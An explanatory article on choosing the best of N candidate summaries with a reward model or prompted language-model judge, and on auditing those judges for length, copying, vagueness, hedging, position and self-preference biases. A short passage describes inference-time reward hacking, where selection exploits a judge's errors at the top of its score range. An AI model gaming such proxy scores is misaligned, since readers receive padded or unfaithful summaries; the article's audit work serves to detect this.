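# Choosing the best of N summaries with a learned judge: length, surface features and faithfulness

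## How best-of-N selection works and what a good summary is

Best-of-N selection, also called reranking, is a way to get better text from a language model without retraining it. In summarisation, one model (the base summariser) writes N candidate summaries of the same document, a second model (the judge) scores them, and the reader receives only the highest-scoring one. N is called the budget.

Best-of-N selection relies on the variation in quality between a language model's attempts at the same summary. If a judge could pick out the good ones, a mediocre summariser sampled many times might match a much better summariser. But the judge's score is only a proxy for how careful readers would rate the summary after checking it against the source, and selection uses only that score.

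### The procedure

For a document $x$, the procedure has three steps.

1. Sample $N$ summaries $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the base summariser, each independently of the others.
2. Give the judge the document together with each candidate, and record the score $r(x, y_i)$.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a study from the company OpenAI, ran these steps with budgets of up to 2,048. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is the setting that controls how far the model strays from its most probable next word, and at a temperature of zero all N candidates would come out the same, which would leave nothing to select. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the whole rule in one line:

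$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the judge's scores. Doubling every score, or adding five to each, leaves the winner unchanged. It also doesn't matter whether the judge can tell an easy document from a hard one, because all the candidates summarize the same document. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the candidate with quality 0.90. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality falls to about 0.74, even if that judge's scores track quality well across prompts.

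Generating more candidates raises the expected top score but takes more computation, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each further candidate adds less than the one before. For example, if scores were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected maximum of $N$ candidates would be $N/(N+1)$, which is 0.50 for one candidate, 0.80 for four and 0.94 for sixteen. These are the judge's scores, and whether the quality of the selected summary rises with them depends on the judge.

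### Where people use it

The obvious time to use best-of-N selection is when generating a summary. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), researchers generated eight summaries from different random seeds and kept the one with the best topic-match score. This improved the base model's results on both of their datasets. It also improved the results of a model they had already trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise a score. Some of the gain was inevitable because the topic-match score was also one of the measures they reported.

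Best-of-N selection is also used to choose training examples. In rejection sampling, developers generate many outputs, keep the ones that a reward model ranks highest, and fine-tune the original model on those. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling as widely used and poorly documented. *SCURank* (2026) applies a related idea to summarization. It ranks several models' summaries of the same document by the importance of the information they contain, so that a new model can learn from the best. A judge's mistake does more harm in training than when it spoils a single summary, because the model being trained learns to imitate it.

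Stiennon and colleagues also sent best-of-N summaries back to human labellers for comparison and added the results to the training data for later judges. The training data for their final reward models therefore included some winners chosen from as many as 512 candidates.

### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is a judge trained on human comparisons to give a text a single score. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons, each a choice between two summaries. Their labellers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data, so the labels are quite noisy.

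To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each summary has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between them. With $y_c$ for the summary the labeller chose and $y_r$ for the one they rejected,

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

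where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

The model scores both summaries, and the loss shrinks as the labeller's choice scores higher relative to the other summary. If the scores are equal, the model gives the labeller's choice a 50% chance, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen summary scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so the loss is largest when the model is confidently wrong.

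The judge is usually a language model with a small addition. Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised summariser and added a layer that outputs one number. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced this pipeline and read the score at the special token that marks the end of the summary, when the model has processed the whole text.

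The loss contains no term for truth, completeness or brevity, so any property that helps predict the labellers' choices can raise a summary's score, even if, like length, it only tends to accompany the better summary. Each comparison involves two summaries of the same document, so the loss determines only the differences between scores within a document. Adding a constant to every score for one document would not change the loss.

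Training does not calibrate the judge's scores across documents. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which only compares summaries of the same document, but it can cause problems in rejection sampling, where developers sometimes pool the completions for all prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones overall. Lambert's textbook gives an example with five prompts and four completions each. Taking the best completion per prompt yields one training example for every prompt, while taking the top five overall would use the third prompt twice and the fifth not at all.

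### How a prompted judge differs

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives its instructions in a prompt. A well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, instructs the model to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, explain its reasoning briefly, and then choose A, B or a tie. *LILO* (2025) contains a version for summaries, in which the model receives the article, a reference summary and an expert's feedback, and must choose a winner for every pair of candidates. The criteria include coverage, faithfulness, readability and conciseness. Changing these criteria requires only editing the prompt, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons and new training.

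A reward model computes its score as a number in its final layer, whereas a prompted judge typically writes its score as text (*J1*, 2025), often after some written reasoning. Written scores tend to be coarse. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score chat replies from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of pairs tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the same model which of two replies was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Tie rates may differ for summaries, but whenever the top candidates share a score, the choice among them is arbitrary.

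*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges, tested prompted models both by having them pick the best of four answers and by having them rate each answer alone, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. So "the judge" in a best-of-N system means a model together with how it is asked to judge.

### What makes a summary good

Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. For detailed evaluations, labellers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes.

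| Axis | Question for the labeller | A mark of 4 | A mark of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Is the summary easy to understand on its own? | Errors or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Do its facts match the post? | At least one substantial claim that the post lacks or contradicts | Nothing incorrect or misleading |
| Coverage | Does it convey the important information? | At least one important piece is missing | Everything important is there |
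| Overall quality | How well does it represent the post? | Acceptable, with much to improve | Excellent |

Accuracy in this rubric is what most of the later literature calls faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports everything a summary says. Any unsupported statement, however small, caps the mark at 5. A summary that silently corrected a poster's mistake would also lose marks, because accuracy is judged against the source rather than the truth.

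Conciseness, which means conveying the content without unneeded words, has no axis of its own but appears in the separate instructions for pairwise comparisons. Those instructions list six qualities in the order essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Labellers were to give more weight to qualities near the top. The reward model learns from these comparisons, so conciseness was meant to have a modest influence on its scores from the start.

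Each of these qualities is easy to achieve alone. "Someone is planning a wedding" may be faithful, coherent and concise, but it tells the reader almost nothing. A copy of the entire post is perfectly faithful and covers everything, but it saves the reader no time. Deciding how much of one quality to give up for more of another is harder, and people disagree about it.

In one of the paper's examples, a woman writes to a Reddit forum about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law is coming along on Friday, and she fears she will break down in the shop and cause offence. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together. Summary A reports doubts about whether to try on dresses and whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B says she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

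Summary A is inaccurate because she never says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B is accurate but leaves out most of her situation. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. To illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, Stiennon and colleagues picked this case from ten on which labellers had disagreed, so it doesn't show how often the conflict arises. It does show that competent readers can prefer an unfaithful summary even when they have the source text.

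If all seven votes entered the training data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap would be $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29 in favour of A, which fairly reflects a near-even split. But best-of-N ignores the size of the gap, so a judge that had learned the labellers' preferences perfectly would choose A, the inaccurate summary, over the other every time. In practice the project usually collected one label per comparison, so a pair like this would mostly enter the data simply as a win for one summary.

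### The datasets and the length limit

Reddit TL;DR (for "too long; didn't read"), one of three datasets that recur in this research, consists of forum posts summarized by their own writers. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). More than half of the posts come from a single forum about relationships.

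CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights that ran beside them, which are flawed as reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. In 13 cases the reference omitted a key point, often because its writer assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. On this dataset, then, resembling the reference is weak evidence that a summary is good.

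XSum pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary. This leaves little room for copying, so XSum is a common test of faithfulness. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses it to train a summariser on pairs of its own outputs, labelled by automatic factuality metrics instead of people.

Length matters even within TL;DR's 24-to-48-token window, because a 48-token summary can say more than a 24-token one. The extra coverage has little visible downside, and labellers reward it. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning came to write summaries closer to the upper limit. When the researchers controlled for length, labellers' preference for these models over the human-written references dropped by about 5%, though the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Some of the apparent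 gain in quality therefore came from writing longer summaries.

The length window applies to the references, but some summaries in the comparison data fall outside it. Huang and colleagues found some as long as 169 tokens, using a slightly different count that puts the longest reference at 53. The median chosen summary is only slightly longer than the median rejected one, at 32 tokens versus 30. Still, in the pairs used to train a judge, longer summaries won slightly more often than not, and the data don't show whether this was because their content was better or because they included more of it.

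*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this kind of doubt in a controlled experiment with 60,000 sampled candidate TL;DR summaries. The experiment treated a reward model's scores as the true quality, then deliberately falsified the scores at the very top of the range, leaving the judge perfect everywhere else. Best-of-N picks its winners from the top of the range, and a larger budget picks them from nearer the extreme, so a judge that is right about almost every summary can still be wrong about the ones it selects. Anyone using the method therefore needs to know when a higher score stops meaning a better summary.

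## Testing what a reward model rewards in a summary

A reward model gives a score without an explanation, so the practical way to find out what raises the score is to change the text and score it again. This audit should come before any selection. For each document, the auditor takes a summary, makes a second version that differs in one feature, and has the reward model score both. Readers with the source in front of them then choose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. When the feature is length, the reward model has a length bias if it scores the longer version higher more often than readers choose it, and best-of-N selection will carry that bias into the summaries it selects.

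### Changing one feature at a time

The auditor needs to measure a feature's causal effect, meaning how much the score changes when only that feature changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is misleading to use the easier method of checking whether long summaries score higher than short ones in an existing set. Long texts usually differ from short ones in other ways too, and a difference in average score mixes the effects of all these differences.

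Language models can write the edited versions cheaply. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But the model tends to change more than it was told to. They demonstrated this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One of these opened "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The two-point difference therefore can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

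The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o put the vowel back, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, which is that the first letter is worth nothing. If $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite that adds the feature to summary $y$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is one that removes it, the measured effect for a summary that starts without the feature is

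$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

and the estimate is the average of $\delta$ over many summaries. Summaries that start with the feature go through the same steps in the opposite order. The estimate is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and if they add to the score independently of the feature. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a model asked to lengthen a summary may add facts and a model asked to shorten it may drop them. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the pairs.

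For several of the best reward models of 2024, the simple comparison gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. One of these models was built to fix length bias and other faults in an earlier model. They estimate that it improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

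### Length bias as an excess over human preference

A causal effect of length on reward is not necessarily a bias, because a longer summary can cover more. The value of that extra coverage depends on how short the summary was to begin with. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that 100 extra characters went with a gain of 0.87 points on the seven-point quality scale for a model whose summaries averaged 175 characters. For the reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the gain was 0.14. A judge that ignored length entirely would miss some of these gains in quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

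The yardstick is therefore what careful readers choose. For each pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model scores the edited version higher and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of readers. Over $n$ pairs,

$$\text{excess} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - h_i), \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - h_i|$$

When the edits add length, a positive excess is length bias. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the readers disagree. The excess can be zero even when miscalibration is high, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

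The miscalibration measure comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), who call the average of $m_i$ the skew. They used double rewriting to make pairs of chat replies that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, so the four reward models' miscalibration on them was only about 15% despite the high rate. On jargon and vagueness, miscalibration exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance.

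Vagueness is the more worrying of the two for summaries, because it is hard to show that a vague summary contradicts its source. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the specific reply is that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one is that it helps with weight and supports health. They suggest that annotators penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to falsify.

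Stiennon and colleagues collected the best evidence on summaries themselves. They had labellers improve existing summaries, then had other labellers and the reward models choose between each original and its edited version. Here is how often the second group of labellers and the reward models preferred the edit.

| Judge | Edit makes the summary shorter | Edit makes it longer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
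| 1.3B reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% | 23.2 points |
| 6.7B reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% | 23.2 points |
| People | 76.2% | 88.6% | 12.4 points |

(The labels 1.3B and 6.7B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.) People also preferred the lengthening edits more often than the shortening edits, by 12.4 points, perhaps because lengthening edits tend to supply something that was missing. The 6.7B model's difference is 23.2 points, and only the 10.8 points beyond the human difference count as bias. Nearly all of that excess comes from the shortening edits, which the model prefers 10.2 points less often than people do. It prefers the lengthening edits only 0.6 points more often. So the bias is mostly a failure to reward good cuts. The paper's main text gives the shortening figures as 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people, which would make the shortfall 13.8 points.

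The larger model scores 2.4 points higher than the smaller one in both columns, so its size improved accuracy without reducing length bias. Across all edits, the 6.7B model preferred the improved version 83.7% of the time, close to the 85.6% for people. This overall figure hides the length bias because, judging by the averages, only about a quarter of the edits made the summary shorter.

The close match on lengthening edits is weak evidence that the model judges individual edits as people do. The 6.7B model and the labellers made the same choice on 80.2% of them, and two judges choosing independently at the same rates would agree on $0.892 \times 0.886 + 0.108 \times 0.114 \approx 80\%$. The comparison is rough because the agreement figure leaves out cases that labellers marked as uncertain, but it suggests that both usually favour the longer edit and that the model is poor at predicting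 which longer edits people will reject. On shortening edits they agreed 65.5% of the time, against about 58% expected by chance.

### Probes for particular flaws

Stiennon and colleagues also built pairs in which one summary was meant to be clearly worse. The figures show how often each reward model chose the better one.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same, with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
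| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Reference | Same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Post title | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Reference | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

The role reversals control for length and vocabulary. Swapping who did what to whom leaves both almost unchanged, so a reward model that scores the reversed summary lower must be using the meaning. Some of the labellers' smaller edits also suggest that the model uses meaning. When one labeller corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her", the score rose by 0.64.

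The added stock question misrepresents these posts, which came from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. The 1.3B model still preferred the version with the question about two times in three. On the relationships forum that supplies most of TL;DR, ending with a plea for advice is natural, and the model had probably learned that good summaries often end that way.

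The 6.7B model largely overcame this flaw but did much worse on the repeated title, scoring the single title higher only 58.4% of the time. It also favoured sentences copied from the post more often. A larger judge can fix one flaw and worsen another, so replacing the judge means repeating the audit. The copied sentences are harder to interpret than the other probes because they may contain information that the reference lacks, and these pairs have no human votes. In separate evaluations on TL;DR, however, labellers rated simple extracts poorly.

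### Agreement with plain length and copying

Another check takes less work because it needs no edited summaries. It counts how often the judge picks the longer of two summaries that one model wrote for the same document, or the one that copies more. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the length of the longest sequence of word pairs that a summary shares with its source, in the same order but possibly with gaps, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary. They ran this check on four summarisers, with the 6.7B reward model as the judge.

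| Summariser | Judge picks longer | Labellers pick longer | Judge picks more copied | Labellers pick more copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, TL;DR | 54.3% | 54.4% | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| 6.7B supervised, TL;DR | 60.3% | 56.9% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| 6.7B after reinforcement learning, TL;DR | 59.8% | 55.8% | 53.4% | 52.7% |
| 6.7B supervised, CNN/DailyMail | 64.7% | 62.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% |

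The same judge appears unbiased on length with the first summariser but favours longer summaries by 3.4 points too much with the second. Given the standard errors, this is the only length gap in the table that clearly exceeds noise. Both the judge and the labellers favour length most on news articles. A length figure measured on one summariser is therefore a poor guide to another, and the audit should use candidates from the base summariser that will supply them in practice.

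These counts are correlations, so they have the weakness that Reber and colleagues describe. The longer of two summaries may also be the better one. The labellers' columns partly correct for this. Across the four summarisers, the reward model agreed with labellers 62.3% to 70.8% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other. On news summaries it matched labellers 66.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for always choosing the longer summary.

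### Where the preferences come from

Some of what a reward model rewards comes from its labellers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers by reinforcement learning on 60,000 human labels. The resulting models, which they called "smart copiers", lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instruction about copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers checked for it as a quick test of accuracy. The labellers preferred the copied summaries even to the human-written references. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the labellers' preferences "did not always match our own". When choosing the best of four summaries on TL;DR, researchers agreed with each other about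 60% of the time and with the labellers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

An audit that compares a reward model with human votes can miss a bias that the humans share. If Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had supplied the votes, the audit would have found little excess preference for copying in the reward model, because the labellers had the same preference. The votes need to come from readers who check the source, and preferably not from the people who labelled the training data.

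In the 2020 project, the researchers trained their labellers much more closely and agreed with them on 77% of two-way choices. After reinforcement learning, the 6.7B summariser copied slightly less than its supervised counterpart (46.0% of word pairs versus 48.9%). OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* acknowledges that the labellers still preferred longer summaries.

A slight preference for longer replies in the training labels can also become a strong one in the reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets of answers and dialogue, not summaries. The longer reply had won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the comparisons. Yet among eight replies to the same prompt, the trained reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, so the correlation was strongest for the dataset whose labels favored length least.

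To see why reward models favor longer replies, Singhal and colleagues followed each training example over several passes through the data. On most comparisons the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell the replies apart. In the examples it learned easily, the longer reply had mostly won. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always chosen the longer reply. The model had learned to prefer length from a few easy examples and applied that preference to the rest. Removing the length imbalance from the data lowered the correlation between length and score to about zero on two datasets, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6% on one and from 70% to 61.9% on the other. On the third dataset the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

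Bharadwaj and colleagues found similar amplification in more recent data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train their reward models, a reply with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

The third source is the narrow training sample. Stiennon and colleagues warn that their reward model was trained on comparisons from only "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries", so its scores for unusual summaries are extrapolations. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with chat replies. They trained reward models on text from 17 language models, then tested them on new prompts, on text from four other models, and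 on both at once. A reward model can keep improving on familiar text while it stalls or gets worse on unfamiliar text, and a test set drawn from the training sources would not reveal this.

### Audits of current reward models

Most of the summarisation figures above describe reward models from 2020, and newer ones behave differently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five newer models, four of them at or near the state of the art. They used school mathematics problems because padding a correct answer leaves it correct. For each problem they prepared a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a wordy correct one (477). A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

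None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, built on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the concise answers but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and appear to have overcorrected. With such a judge, best-of-N selection could favour summaries that are too short and leave out important content, so the audit has to include both edits that lengthen summaries and edits that shorten them.

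The correlation with length has also shrunk. With 64 candidates per prompt, Fein and colleagues measured an average absolute correlation of 0.10 on general chat prompts and 0.076 on mathematics. Length accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores among candidates at a correlation of 0.10, compared with about half at the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues recorded.

Other preferences have persisted. All five models favoured confident wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, and opening a correct answer with an expression of doubt cut their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This could hurt faithfulness, because a summary of a cautious source should keep its "may" and "might". The experiment tested hedges expressing the speaker's own doubt ("I'm not entirely sure") rather than a source's, so an audit for summarisation needs pairs of summaries with and without the source's hedges. Fein and colleagues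 also found that scores depend slightly on how closely a text resembles the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, though each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 in magnitude. This dependence on style matters most when the candidates come from several summarisers.

Two further audits suggest features to test. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models with controlled changes to their inputs. It reports that changes to length and structure cause significant problems, and suggests that some models may match words more than meaning. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for explanations of one model's scores on 50 pairs of replies and tested those explanations with edited versions of the replies. The likely flaws it identified include rewarding redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language.

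These audits used chat replies, mathematics and general knowledge questions, so they suggest which biases to test for in summarisation but don't show whether those biases will be present. A reasonable set of edits for summaries would pad the text without adding facts, shorten it without losing any, replace paraphrase with copied wording, make specific claims vague, drop a hedge, and append a stock closing line. Role reversals can serve as the control. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and overlap as the share of a reply's tokens that also appear in the prompt. When the prompt is the source document, overlap approximates copying, and the two measures together can confirm that an edit changed the intended feature.

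The number of pairs limits how small a bias the test can detect. With 100 pairs, a preference rate near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a length bias the size of the one in Stiennon and colleagues' model could be hard to distinguish from noise. With 500 pairs, the error falls to about 2 points. The auditor should also record how far each edit moves the score, since a preference rate counts only the direction of the change. Padding that adds 0.1 to the score will seldom decide the winner if the candidates for a document typically differ by a whole point, but it often will if the top candidates are within 0.1 of each other.

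## Testing a prompted language model as judge

A prompted judge is a language model together with its instructions, so any test has to cover both. The paired edits used to audit a reward model work here too, but a prompted judge also needs checks for position bias (favouring a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt) and self-preference (favouring text its own model wrote).

### Choices in setting up the judge

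A prompted judge can score each candidate alone, compare candidates two at a time, or rank them all in one list. Scoring them alone takes $N$ calls and removes any effect of candidate order, but it produces more ties than pairwise comparison. Comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ calls, which is 120 for 16 candidates, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, but one mistaken verdict can eliminate the best summary. Ranking a list takes one call, but the candidates can be listed in too many orders to try them all.

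The judge can give one overall verdict or a separate mark for each quality. An overall verdict lets fluent writing make up for missing content unnoticed. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had crowd workers rate human-written summaries against those of five language models. On a five-point scale, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness (coverage) and faithfulness, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence. Separate marks show this trade-off, but best-of-N still needs a single winner, so the developer has to decide how much each quality counts.

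A judge of faithfulness needs to see the source document, or it can only guess whether a claim is plausible. But even with the source, a judge can make little use of it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar problem in judges that compare answers about an image. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on data where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a related fault in text judges, which favour specific details such as figures and citations without checking that they are correct. In best-of-N, a judge with that fault would score a summary higher for including an invented number.

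### Order of presentation

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave pairs of identical answers to five judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B), and none favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. Identical texts are an easy test because a judge can detect the match and call a tie. On 400 pairs of different chat answers, Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the winner changed. This raised GPT-4o's tie rate from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%.

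The order in which summaries are presented also affects a judge's verdict. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that judges were most likely to choose by position when the two summaries were most alike. Smaller judges tended to pick the first summary, and larger judges the second. Candidates from a single base summariser often resemble each other, so order is likely to affect which one is chosen in best-of-N.

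Judging each pair in both orders exposes position bias but leaves some pairs without a winner. On 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better and the other superficially attractive, treating disagreements as ties lowered the accuracy of Soumik's judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because every tie counted as an error. A developer using best-of-N needs a rule for breaking ties. Choosing at random is safe, but always keeping the first candidate brings the position bias back.

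### Preference for machine-written summaries

Fang and colleagues also tested whether judges favour machine-written summaries over human ones. They took 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum with human summaries of 95 to 105 words. To limit the influence of length, they asked language models for summaries of about 100 words, and collected 6,744. Nine judges with 1 to 12 billion parameters made over 94,000 judgments between machine and human summaries. A preference counted only if it held whichever summary was shown first.

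The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for the machine summary weakened as the two summaries shared more words and phrases. When average overlap was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 7B Mistral judge chose the machine summary less than a quarter of the time, and most of its other verdicts depended on the order of the two summaries.

The judges favoured other models' summaries as well as their own, including those of a model with only 1 billion parameters, so self-preference alone doesn't seem to explain this. Some of the preference may be justified. Half the articles came from CNN/DailyMail, whose reference summaries often omit key points, so a machine summary with low overlap could have included something the reference missed. Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings of quality to check this against.

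Liu and colleagues measured self-preference more directly. They had five language models each judge summaries by all five, then calculated the results with and without each model's marks for its own work. Including those marks cut the human summaries' lead over Claude on faithfulness from 0.49 points to 0.26. Claude supplied one of the five marks in that average, so a change of 0.23 implies that it rated its own summaries more than a point above the other judges' average. Some of that difference could be because Claude marks all summaries leniently.

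In ordinary best-of-N, one model writes all the candidates, so a judge's preference for that model's summaries applies to every candidate and doesn't change the winner. Self-preference does more harm when several models supply candidates, or when the same judge later compares the winners with another system's summaries.

### Separating padding from completeness

A judge that prefers longer texts may be rewarding length itself or the additional content. Soumik used two tests to separate these possibilities, with responses to mathematics, coding, factual, creative writing and instruction-following prompts rather than summaries.

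The first test paired 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, with versions expanded to an average of 178 words without new facts. A judge that does not reward length should rate the two versions equally. The second test paired 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, with versions cut to about 40% of their length. The judge should prefer the complete answer. A judge that rewards content passes both tests, but rewarding length alone is enough to pass only the second.

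The table gives the judge's preference for the longer answer in the expansion test, which is the percentage of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the percentage in which it chose the shorter one. The last column shows how often the judge chose the complete answer in the truncation test.

| Judge | Expansion, plain prompt | Expansion, reasoning first | Expansion, reasoning and rubric, both orders | Truncation, plain prompt |
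|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +40 | +32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +32 | +36 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +44 | +46 | +56 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +26 | +28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +6 | +14 | 100% |

All five judges recognised the complete answer, but the two Gemini models and Llama also rewarded padding. GPT-4o and Claude did not reward padding with the plain prompt, but both favoured the longer answer with more elaborate prompts. The prompt can therefore change the direction of a judge's length preference as well as its size.

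The samples are small. Claude's −12 means that it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the model asked to expand the original wrote something shorter. Soumik counted whichever text was longer, so these pairs did not test padding as intended. The truncation test may also be too easy, since a text that stops partway through its argument is plainly incomplete. A summary that leaves out one important fact but ends normally would be harder to spot.

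The prompt that combined reasoning with a rubric and was run in both orders also brought some judges closer to human preferences on the 400 chat comparisons. Agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. But these three judges also became more favourable to padding, so a developer who chose the prompt by overall agreement alone would have made the length bias worse without noticing.

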